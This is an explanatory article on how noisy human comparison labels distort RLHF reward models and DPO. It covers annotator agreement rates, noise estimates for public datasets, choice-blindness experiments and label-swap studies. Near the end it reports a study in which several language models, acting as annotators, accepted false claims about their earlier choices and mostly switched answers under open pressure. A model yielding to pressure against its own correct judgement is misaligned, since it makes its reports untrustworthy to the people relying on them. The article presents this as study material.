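# Correcting misranked preferences caused by noisy human comparison labels

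## Preference labels, reward models and misranking

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt and record which one is better. Developers fit a reward model to those records and train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Annotators sometimes mark the worse response as better. The reward model can then score worse responses above better ones, and further training pushes the language model towards the worse kind. Researchers have proposed a range of corrections, from altered training losses to better use of annotators, and nearly all of them build on the same few components.

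According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nobody can write down a precise loss function for what people want from a model's answers, so preference data such as comparisons serves as a proxy.

### From the annotator's screen to a trained model

Much of the present method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them. The researchers recorded "equal" as half a vote for each clip and left out the pairs that contractors declined to compare. The best-known early case for language models is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues,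 2022). The researchers had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 preference pairs per prompt.

An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks one. The dataset then records the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. Some datasets keep more detail. In MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs analysed in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), four annotators judged each pair and could declare a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. But *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) points out that most datasets either use a single rater or release only the aggregated verdict. Anyone who trains on them later cannot tell an immediate choice from a random guess.

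To build the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took a language model already trained on human-written demonstrations, removed its final layer, and trained it to output a single number for a prompt and response. During reinforcement learning, the language model wrote a response to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and the proximal policy optimization algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for drifting away from the starting model kept the language model from over-optimizing for high scores.

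No annotator judges the responses generated at this last stage, so the language model learns from the reward model's ranking of them, even when that ranking is wrong.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the pairwise loss

Getting from a label to a score takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams. Under it, the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B depends only on the reward gap, the score of A minus the score of B:

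P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 6 gives 99.75%. Christiano and colleagues remark that chess ratings work the same way, with the difference in Elo points between two players used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

Training adjusts the scores so that the recorded labels become as probable as possible. For one pair the quantity to minimise is

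loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is −log 0.881, or about 0.127. If it scores the chosen response 2 points below, the loss is −log 0.119, or about 2.127. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.693. The slope of the loss has a magnitude of 0.119 in the first case and 0.881 in the second, so it is about seven times as steep when the label conflicts with the current scores as when it agrees with them. This is appropriate when the label is correct, but the formula doesn't account for the possibility that the label is wrong.

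Each preference probability depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a reward of 3.1 is meaningful only in comparison with other rewards. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, go further and argue that a reward model needs only to rank responses correctly, since its purpose is to identify the good ones. This holds best when a developer generates several responses and keeps the top-scoring one. For full reinforcement learning, *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward models, found that accurate ranking is necessary for good results but does not guarantee them.

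Reward modelling also uses the Bradley-Terry model in a setting far from its original use. Sun and colleagues contrast it with a public leaderboard where people cast more than 1.7 million votes between 130 chatbots, an average of over 26,000 matches per chatbot. A response in a preference dataset is typically compared only once, so the reward model has to infer its score from other, similar text, and there is no second vote on the same pair to help correct a mistaken first one.

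Sun and colleagues interpret the formula as assuming that every response has one true value, that each annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias, and that the difference between the biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. If the true values differ by 2, about 12% of annotators will pick the lower-valued response. Under this interpretation, those choices are ordinary variation rather than mistakes.

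People also make mistakes that have nothing to do with how close the responses are, so their error rate does not fall to zero even when the choice is obvious. To account for this, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random. For a large gap, such as 6, this raises the predicted rate of wrong choices from about one in 400 comparisons to about one in 19. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated annotators, also models the two sources of error separately. It first draws a preference from the Bradley-Terry model, then reverses it with a fixed probability.

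### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the goal of the reinforcement learning stage, which is high reward minus a penalty for drift, and solved for the language model that achieves it best. Rearranged, the solution expresses the reward through the language model's own probabilities:

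implicit reward of y = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y after prompt x, π₀ is the same probability under a frozen starting copy called the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A further term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from the other's. A response gains reward when the model makes it more probable than the reference model does. Substituting this implicit reward into the pairwise loss above gives a loss that trains the language model directly on preference pairs. Since the loss has the same form, a wrong label harms training in the same way, and researchers have written many of their corrections for DPO.

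### Flipped labels and misranked pairs

"Misranked preference" can refer to an error in the data or in the model. A flipped label is a data error in which the recorded preference is the reverse of what it should be. If a trained model gives the worse of two responses a higher score or probability, the pair is misranked. Flipped labels can cause misranked pairs, but either can occur without the other.

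Reward models misrank many pairs whose labels are correct. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) examined 50 pairs from a standard benchmark, chosen from those that the paper's ten best reward models most often got wrong. Three doctoral students in language processing gave each pair a new label, and the majority label matched the benchmark's for 98% of the pairs. Reward models also make mistakes on pairs that are not a matter of taste. In *VerifyBench* (2025), where each pair contains a correct and an incorrect answer, reward models without a reference answer scored below 80%.

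DPO can leave a model assigning higher probability to the rejected response even after training on the label. Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a public set of human comparisons and examined the pairs where the starting model gave the rejected response the higher probability. By the point of lowest validation loss, training had reversed fewer than 10% of them. The DPO loss measures change relative to the starting model, so the chosen response can gain substantially on the rejected one and still be less probable. For example, suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model's log-probability for the rejected response is 20 higher than for the chosen one. The loss starts at 0.693, and any fall below that makes the implicit reward gap positive, so by that measure the pair is correctly ordered. But the chosen response doesn't become the more probable one until the loss falls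 below 0.127. Chen and colleagues give more weight to the probabilities because those determine what the model writes.

A flipped label does not always produce a misranked pair. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns first and fit individual wrong labels later. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) builds this tendency into its training procedure. If a hundred similar pairs are labelled correctly and one is flipped, a reward model may well rank all of them correctly for a while, and the flipped pair is visible only by its persistently high loss. DPO's inertia could similarly protect a model that already favoured the better response before training. This protection is limited because reward models tend to memorise wrong labels (*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, 2026).

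Flipped labels make accuracy figures hard to interpret. Checking a model against the recorded labels counts it as wrong when it ranks a mislabeled pair correctly and as right when it reproduces the flipped label. Some of the "errors" that DPO failed to correct in Chen and colleagues' experiment may have been errors by the annotators.

### What counts as noise

"Noise" in this literature covers at least four situations that call for different remedies. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) treats differences between annotators, small differences in quality and faulty labels as separate problems, each with its own family of methods. Faulty labels need to be divided further by whether the annotator could have done better.

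A slip is a mistake the annotator would correct on a second look, such as a misclick or an error caused by skimming or fatigue. Xu and Jurgens (2026) note in *Beyond Consensus*, their survey of annotator disagreement, that some carelessness is deliberate, since annotators may choose labels to maximise their pay.

In a near tie, the two responses are about equally good, but the annotator still has to pick one. With a reward gap of 0.2, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that annotators will choose the higher-reward response about 55% of the time. The same annotator may choose differently on another day without either choice being a mistake. The harm comes from the label format, which records a nearly indifferent choice and a confident one identically.

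Annotators sometimes lack the expertise to judge what they are comparing. Someone who cannot follow a proof may sincerely prefer a fluent but invalid proof over a correct one, and will make the same choice on a second look. Adding annotators with the same training does not help much either. Xu and Jurgens point out that on complex tasks, experts may be outnumbered in a majority vote.

Real disagreement differs from labeling error because each annotator reports a preference correctly. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in over 30% of the pairs across two datasets, and traced more than 75% of the disagreements to causes such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. For example, one prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other 53, and people differ on which they would rather read. Reward models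 trained in the standard way failed to reflect such disagreement, giving divisive pairs reward gaps similar to those for pairs on which annotators agreed.

Strictly speaking, only slips and incompetent judgements produce flipped labels, because only in those cases is there a definite preference for the label to reverse. A developer can choose the majority's taste as the target and count every dissenting vote as an error, but that is a policy about whom the model should please, and a method that "corrects" such votes enforces that policy. OpenAI acknowledged a version of this point in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), its public account of InstructGPT, which says that the procedure aligns the model with its labelers and researchers, with no guarantee that a broader group would agree.

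Cutting across all this is the question of where the errors fall. Let p be the probability that a faithful label would favour response A, and let ε be the flip rate, the probability that the label is flipped. Xu and colleagues write the probability that the recorded label favours A as

(1 − ε) p + ε (1 − p)

When p is 0.88 and the flip rate ε is 0.2, the recorded preference for A drops to 0.73. Under random noise, ε is the same for every pair. Christiano and colleagues' 10% chance of a random answer is an example, with a flip rate of 5% because half of the random answers are correct by chance. Under instance-dependent noise, ε varies with the content of the pair. Xu and colleagues argue for this version because long responses strain an annotator's attention and convoluted text is hard to judge. They therefore estimate ε for each pair from features such as length.

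*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* likewise treats instance-dependent noise as the typical case in preference data, while most general methods for noisy labels assume a uniform error rate. The difference matters most when the error rate ε exceeds one half for some pairs. A uniform rate of 20% weakens every preference but reverses none, whereas an average of 20% can include a class of pairs that annotators usually get wrong. For those pairs, a larger dataset only makes the wrong order look more certain.

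An invented example shows how an ordinary oversight can misrank a pair. The prompt is "I take one tablet every 8 hours and had the first at 7 am. When are the next two due? Answer in one sentence." Response A correctly says that they are due at 3 pm and 11 pm. Response B takes four friendly sentences, explains why regular spacing matters, and wrongly gives the times as 3 pm and 10 pm. The annotator, who has already compared forty pairs that afternoon, sees that B is fuller, checks only its first time, and marks it as better. If the reward model had scored A 2 points above B, its loss on this pair is now 2.127, and the next update lowers A's score and raises B's. With the correct label, the loss would have been 0.127.

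## How often human comparisons are wrong, and why

The annotator in the tablet example was plainly wrong, because the times of the next two doses can be calculated. Most comparisons can't be checked this way, so nobody can directly count the errors in a preference dataset. Researchers instead measure how often two people agree, how often one person gives the same answer on different days, or how often two ways of asking the same question get the same answer. These agreement rates mostly fall between 60% and 80%, and converting them into accuracy rates requires assumptions that often don't hold.

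### Agreement between annotators

Ouyang and colleagues chose InstructGPT's labelers with a screening test, trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. These labelers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, with a margin of 1.5 points. A separate group, who had taken no screening test and produced no training data, agreed on 77.3%. The test was designed to select for sensitivity to harmful content and to the preferences of different demographic groups, not for higher agreement. In the earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers comparing summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time.

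*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a lower figure, about 63%, but this measures how often crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers, on about 320 pairs that the researchers suspected were a poor sample of the data. Anthropic had picked its workers for the quality of their conversations with the model rather than for their labels, and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. At one point roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data, so one person's habits could affect a sizeable share of the labels.

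Strict selection of annotators doesn't guarantee high agreement. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of instruction following, researchers tested 50 crowdworkers with university degrees and excellent approval records, and hired 16 who correctly judged at least nine of ten pairs in which the two responses were easy to tell apart. On the benchmark's own pairs, agreement among the 16 averaged 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 task categories.

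### From agreement to accuracy

Two people who toss coins agree half the time, so 50% is the floor for these figures. To get from agreement to accuracy, suppose that every pair has one correct label and that two annotators make their mistakes independently. Call their accuracies q₁ and q₂. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)

If two annotators each pick the better response 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of pairs. They disagree on the other 32%, although each annotator is wrong on only 20%. Agreement also doesn't prove that a label is correct, since both annotators pick the worse response on 4% of pairs.

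For two equally accurate annotators, we can run the calculation backwards:

accuracy = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement then implies an accuracy of about 84%, or a flip rate of 16%. Anthropic's 63% agreement implies a crowdworker flip rate of about 25% if researchers and crowdworkers were equally reliable, or 37% if the researchers were always right.

The assumption that each pair has one correct label matters just as much. If half the pairs in a dataset had an obvious winner and the other half were exact ties, annotators would agree on all the obvious pairs and on half of the ties. Their agreement rate would be 75%, even though nobody had made a mistake.

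The summarization data allow a rough check on whether exact ties or independent errors better explain the disagreement between labelers. On pairs with enough shared labels, the most common choice among three labelers matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, against 72% for a single labeler. If all the disagreement came from exact ties, the figure would have stayed at 72%. The model with independent errors predicts a rise to 78%. So the labelers' choices shared a tendency that voting could bring out, at least for summaries.

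Voting among labelers can't show whether the preference they share is correct. If labelers and researchers are both misled by a fluent summary that misstates its source, their agreement rises even though their labels become less accurate.

### The same person asked twice

Asking the same person the same question twice rules out differences in taste between people as a cause of inconsistent answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. They were about as well placed as anyone to judge which answer suited them, and the researchers had chosen pairs whose answers differed substantially.

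Ten participants came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. By the formula above, we'd expect this rate from people who depart from a stable preference one time in five. The scale allowed "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may have been to a tie rather than to the other answer.

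Choices that participants first marked "much better" held up in 73.9% of cases, and "slightly better" choices in 58.6%. It is plausible that stronger preferences hold up more often, but with only 46 and 29 comparisons in the two groups, a gap this size could easily arise by chance. Even the overall figure has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

People seem more consistent when they give ratings. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a delay, with the responses in reverse order. They repeated their exact rating of overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases, and no rating moved by more than one point. They were judging similarity rather than preference, but the result suggests how modest instability can change many labels, since a shift that moves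 a rating by only one point can reverse a forced choice between two nearly equal responses.

### Ratings against rankings

The format of a question can also change the answer. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected judgements on 500 pairs of responses in two formats. Thirteen crowdworkers scored responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw the two responses side by side and chose one or called them equal. The researchers combined three workers' judgements in each format and checked whether the higher-scoring response was also the preferred one. They report that the two formats disagreed on 58% of pairs, although their breakdown of the human results adds up to 59.4%.

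Most of the disagreement between the two formats involves ties. On about 45% of the pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners on another 14.2%, which is about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

Some of that conflict is ordinary disagreement between people, because different workers labeled in each format. Even within the side-by-side format, a fourth worker matched the combined verdict of the other three only 62.7% of the time, where a tie in only one of the two verdicts counted as half a match.

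The workers' written explanations suggest that the labeling format matters too. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words. Workers who scored the responses one at a time checked them against these rules. They gave one response a 4, and gave the other a 2 because it was far too long and had no blank. Two of the three workers who compared the responses side by side preferred the one that had scored 2. One explained that it "manages to make a riddle out of it". A dataset of pairwise labels would record that response as chosen, but not that it broke the rules.

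### Noise estimates for public datasets

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* gives what look like direct error rates for five public datasets. The estimates are 38.97% for HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and 47.77% for SHP, another large set of human preferences. The other three are far lower, at 6.09% for UltraFeedback, 3.58% for HelpSteer and 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF.

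The researchers obtained these numbers using Cleanlab, an open-source library, without having anyone reread the responses. Cleanlab compares each recorded label with the prediction of a classifier that wasn't trained on that example, and flags the example when the prediction confidently contradicts the label. The noise ratio is the fraction of examples flagged, which for HH-RLHF is 125,334 out of 321,600.

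A flag means that the classifier disagrees with the label, but the classifier may be wrong. On a dataset with two equally common labels, a classifier that learned nothing would flag about half the examples. SHP's 47.77% is close to that rate. If every flag were a labeling error, SHP's labels would be barely better than coin tosses, but the rate could equally mean that the classifier could not predict them.

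The 321,600 figure for HH-RLHF is roughly twice the 162,000 or so comparisons listed in Anthropic's paper. This suggests that the researchers entered each response as a separate example, labelled good if it was chosen and bad if it was rejected, which would fit their method of scoring responses one at a time. But a preference label is relative to the other response in the pair. Suppose that a response worth 6 out of 10 loses to an 8 in one pair, and an equally good response beats a 4 in another. Both labels are correct, but a classifier that scores each response separately has to get one of them wrong.

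Low estimates are no more reliable than high ones. A language model produced UltraFeedback's labels, and if it consistently overrated long answers, a classifier trained on those labels would learn the same bias and Cleanlab would not flag the errors. The paper uses its estimates to decide how much data to discard during training. They may be good enough for that, but they don't measure how many labels are flipped.

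### Why annotators choose the worse response

Close pairs are the best-documented source of unreliable labels. In the summarization project, labelers' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest, so the range reflects skill as well as difficulty. Bansal and colleagues found that the two responses differed by an average of 1.58 points when ratings and rankings gave the same winner, and by 1.28 points when they gave opposite winners. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even between labelers who understand the task similarly and are trying to be consistent.

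Better models may make this worse, because annotators then have to choose between two good answers. Anthropic's researchers looked only at pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and found that their reward model predicted people's choices less accurately as they raised the threshold. They suggest this happens because fine distinctions are harder to learn, good responses are scarcer in the training data, and the scores of good responses are closer together. Accuracy fell even though Anthropic had already dropped every comparison that a worker marked with the weakest available preference.

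The evidence on fatigue is much thinner. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* names fatigue and inattention as causes of noise but measures neither. Some cases do look like carelessness. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe an annotator who rated the same response twice, giving it 47 out of 100 one time and 1 the other. The response only repeated the user's prompt, so the annotator probably had not read it properly when giving it 47. But they also report that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, so removing careless workers would leave much of the problem in place.

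Agreement rates understate the harm from missing expertise, because two workers who both fail to check a response can make the same mistake and agree. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred responses with broken web links, which they could have caught by clicking on them.

A lack of knowledge can also make annotators disagree with one another. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well assistants support users' control over their own decisions, 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 responses. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the average worker's agreement with the mean score of the others was 0.320. OpenAI's o3 model reached 0.583 against the mean human score. The researchers inspected disagreements between the model and the workers and tended to side with the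 model. They suggested that the workers lacked domain knowledge or had spent too little time.

Instructions can also leave annotators answering different questions. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 61.65% of pairs when they gave one overall verdict. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed on 69.00% of pairs for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. An overall verdict leaves each worker to decide how to weigh safety against helpfulness. Some criteria are also easier to agree on than others. Annotators for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark of reward models, agreed on 70% of pairs for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness.

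Even "helpful" is ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each can apply their own interpretation consistently, so asking them again will not reveal the disagreement. Sometimes the instructions change which label is correct. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same pair of responses could correctly receive opposite labels in the two stages.

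Workers can record the wrong preference even when the instructions are clear. In an early version of Anthropic's harmlessness task, workers had to provoke the model into harmful replies and then choose the least harmful one. Some confused the two aims and recorded the wrong response.

### Opinions formed on the spot

Sometimes an annotator has no prior preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research going back to 1964, when political scientist Philip Converse found that many people answered the same political question almost at random when asked it months apart. People often answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

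Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a public dataset of human ratings of AI responses, for annotators who had rated an identical exchange more than once. They examined 44 cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator had rated a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classed 25 cases as "non-attitudes", where the annotator had no real opinion, and 14 as preferences constructed during the task. For example, one annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and later as evasive.

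These 44 cases illustrate the kinds of instability but not how common each is in preference data, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also depends partly on content. For example, a swing in ratings of a greeting counts as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have an opinion about. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete responses can be easier than answering an abstract question, and that many such choices probably rest on stable preferences. The choice-blindness experiments in the next section test whether annotators notice when someone swaps their choice.

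In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of each of 150 single prompts, rather than compare responses. Filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The study deliberately favoured borderline cases, where a small change in who is rating can push the majority across the midpoint of the scale.

The paper's appendix also suggests a smaller effect. When Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters drawn only from the more consistent half, the majority verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. It changed on 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% is close to the sum of the two counts, 28 out of 150, and the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters would be the 11.3%.

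The measure of inconsistency divides the spread of a rater's scores within one theme, such as self-harm, by the spread expected in a random selection of that rater's scores. An "inconsistent" rater has therefore not necessarily changed their mind about the same prompt. PluriHarms requests range from benign to plainly harmful, so prompts on one theme can deserve very different scores. A rater who distinguishes carefully between them may come out as less consistent than one who condemns the whole theme. This might help explain why the "consistent" raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters by this measure would produce a better reward model.

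## How wrong labels become wrong rewards

Random flips shrink the reward gaps that a model learns, while errors concentrated on one kind of pair can reverse them.

### What random flips do to a reward gap

Recall that if a faithful label favours response A with probability P, and the flip rate is ε, the recorded label favours A with probability (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P). Collecting terms gives

recorded preference for A = P + (1 − 2P) ε

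Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that, for flip rates below one half, a model that fully minimises the DPO loss on noisy labels learns this probability instead of P. The same holds for a reward model, whose loss has the same form.

If the true probability P of preferring response A is 0.7 and the flip rate is 0.3, the recorded preference is 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.58. The reward gap is the inverse logistic function of the probability, log(P / (1 − P)), so it falls from 0.85 to 0.32. Response A still scores higher, but by less than half the correct margin.

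Subtracting one half from both sides shows why the order survives:

recorded preference − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(P − ½)

When the flip rate ε is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive and the recorded preference keeps its direction. Above one half, the factor is negative and the preference reverses. For example, if P = 0.7 and the flip rate is 0.6, the recorded preference for A is 0.46 and the reward gap is −0.16, so the worse response scores higher.

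Flipped labels shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones. With 30% of labels flipped, no recorded preference probability can exceed 0.7, so no recorded gap can exceed 0.85. A true gap of 6 shrinks to 0.84 and a true gap of 0.85 shrinks to 0.32, which reduces the ratio between them from about seven to less than three.

The shrunken gaps also no longer add up. If A is 2 points better than B, and B is 2 points better than C, then A is 4 points better than C. With 30% flips, the labels imply gaps of 0.63, 0.63 and 0.81, but the first two add up to 1.26. No set of scores fits all three comparisons, so the reward model's scores can only approximate them.

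The shrinkage comes from the slope of the training loss, which determines how strongly each label affects the scores. If 10 labels are flipped among 100 similar pairs with obvious winners, all the labels at first have about the same strength of effect, so the 90 correct ones widen the gap between the winner's score and the loser's. As the gap widens, the correct labels have less effect and the flipped ones have more. At a gap of 2.2, the slope is 0.1 for each correct label and 0.9 for each flipped one. The gap stops growing there because the opposing effects are equal (90 × 0.1 = 10 × 0.9). A developer who knows the flip rate can undo the shrinkage with an adjusted loss.

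### Errors concentrated on one kind of pair

Now suppose that annotators tend to favour a long answer with a mistake over a short correct one, as in the tablet example. They choose wrongly on 60% of such pairs and on 20% of all others. If such pairs make up a quarter of the dataset, the overall flip rate is 30%, as in the first calculation. But the reward model now learns the wrong order for that quarter of the pairs, and it can apply the same preference for long, flawed answers to new responses.

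Xu and colleagues let the flip rate vary with a pair's content, whereas *ROPO*'s theorem assumes the same rate for every pair. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* gives a similar result for reward models that score responses one at a time. The expected loss on each response is a weighted average of the loss against the correct label and the loss against wrong labels. The weight on the wrong labels is the response's error rate, so they dominate the training signal where that rate is high.

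### One label per pair

These formulas describe a limit in which the model sees many labels on similar pairs and learns how often each response wins. But most preference pairs have only one label. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing one person's recorded preference with a preference that everyone shares. If everyone shares the preference, training should widen the reward gap between the two responses without limit. But the loss also keeps falling as the gap grows when only one person has labelled the pair. A model large enough to treat a flipped pair separately from the similar pairs around it can therefore lower its loss by memorising the wrong label.

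A single label also gives little evidence about whether it is flipped. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) considers a case where half of all labels are flipped, and an ideal judge who knows the true reward gap must decide from one label whether it is flipped. The judge's lowest possible error rate is 1 / (1 + exp(gap)), which is 30% for a gap of 0.85 and 12% for a gap of 2. Finding every flip in a dataset requires gaps that grow with the logarithm of the dataset's size. For 160,000 pairs, that logarithm is about 12, far larger than the gap on a typical comparison.

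There is some direct evidence of memorisation. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2, whose human labels grade each preference on a seven-level scale. After five passes through the data, the model predicted the exact level for 60.2% of the training pairs but only 29.7% of unseen pairs, so much of what it had learned was specific to the labels it had seen.

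But when Afsharrad and colleagues replaced every label with a random one, the model barely fit even its training set. At their low learning rate, five passes were not enough to memorise thousands of arbitrary labels. So how much a model memorises probably depends on the length of training and the learning rate, as well as on the model's size. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) tries to limit memorisation by gradually replacing the labels with the model's own predicted probabilities, so that rarely seen comparisons change the rewards less.

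### Annotators who miss a swapped choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators catch their own wrong labels when shown what they recorded, using a method from psychology called choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose between two faces, then were shown the one they had rejected and asked to justify their choice. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

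Wu recruited 50 crowdworkers, who each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After each of ten comparisons, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four of these ten pages showed the response the participant had rejected.

Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never did. One of them had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The answer swapped in for it called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

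The participants' reasons were more mixed than one would expect from the 91% failure rate. Only 42 of the 200 drew on the response shown on the page. Another 69 described the response the participant had actually chosen, and 71 were too vague to match to either. So in about a third of cases, people seem to have remembered what they liked and either overlooked the swap or not bothered to report it.

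The 91% figure is not an error rate for labels, because the swaps came after participants had made their choices, which doesn't happen in ordinary annotation. But the result weakens the case for a review step that shows annotators only the response they supposedly preferred. Wu acknowledges that professional annotation platforms often keep both responses on screen, which might help people notice a mistake.

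Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models, since developers often use them in place of human annotators. Each model compared 200 pairs, and after each comparison Wu sent a calmly worded message claiming that the model had made the opposite choice. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Their original reasoning was still in the conversation, which made the error easy to spot. When Wu had the models give only their choice, without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still rejected nearly every false claim.

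Open pressure was more effective. When Wu told the models that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider, the median model switched to it 91.4% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may differ for current ones.

### Reward models trained on swapped labels

To measure how flipped labels affect rewards, Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, then trained reward models on the results. Wu used two models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), and kept the original labels on the test pairs.

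Wu measured the strength of the reward signal by the average reward gap between chosen and rejected test responses. Curves fitted to the results suggest this signal halves when 16.3% of labels are swapped in DeBERTa's training data and 32.6% in Gemma's. The shrinkage formula predicts halving at about 25% for small gaps, which are multiplied by 1 − 2ε. Larger gaps should halve at a lower swap rate, which could account for DeBERTa's lower figure. Gemma's higher figure may reflect the short training, since one pass through the data can end well before the model reaches the limit the formula describes.

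Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs where the chosen response scores higher, fell much less. DeBERTa lost 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, it lost 17.4 points and fell to chance level. Wu's description of accuracy as "virtually unchanged" while the signal halves is fair at low swap rates, but at 30% the model had lost about a quarter of its advantage over chance.

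Accuracy also hides changes that cancel out. The model trained with 10% of labels swapped ordered 11.3% of test pairs differently from the clean model. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so almost as many pairs must have moved from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Some of these changes would probably happen between any two training runs.

Errors in the test labels hide even more of the damage, because the shrinkage formula applies to them too. If a quarter of the test labels are flipped at random, a real loss of 5 points shows up as 2.5. A statistical comparison of several models detected even the 10% swap, but it relied on reward models trained on the unswapped labels, which developers don't have. Wu points to a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went unnoticed for months after release. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

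On the test pairs, the swaps weakened the rankings more than they reversed them. With the original labels, DeBERTa ranked 39.0% of the pairs correctly with high confidence. When half the labels were swapped, this share fell to almost zero, but the share of confident wrong rankings did not rise.

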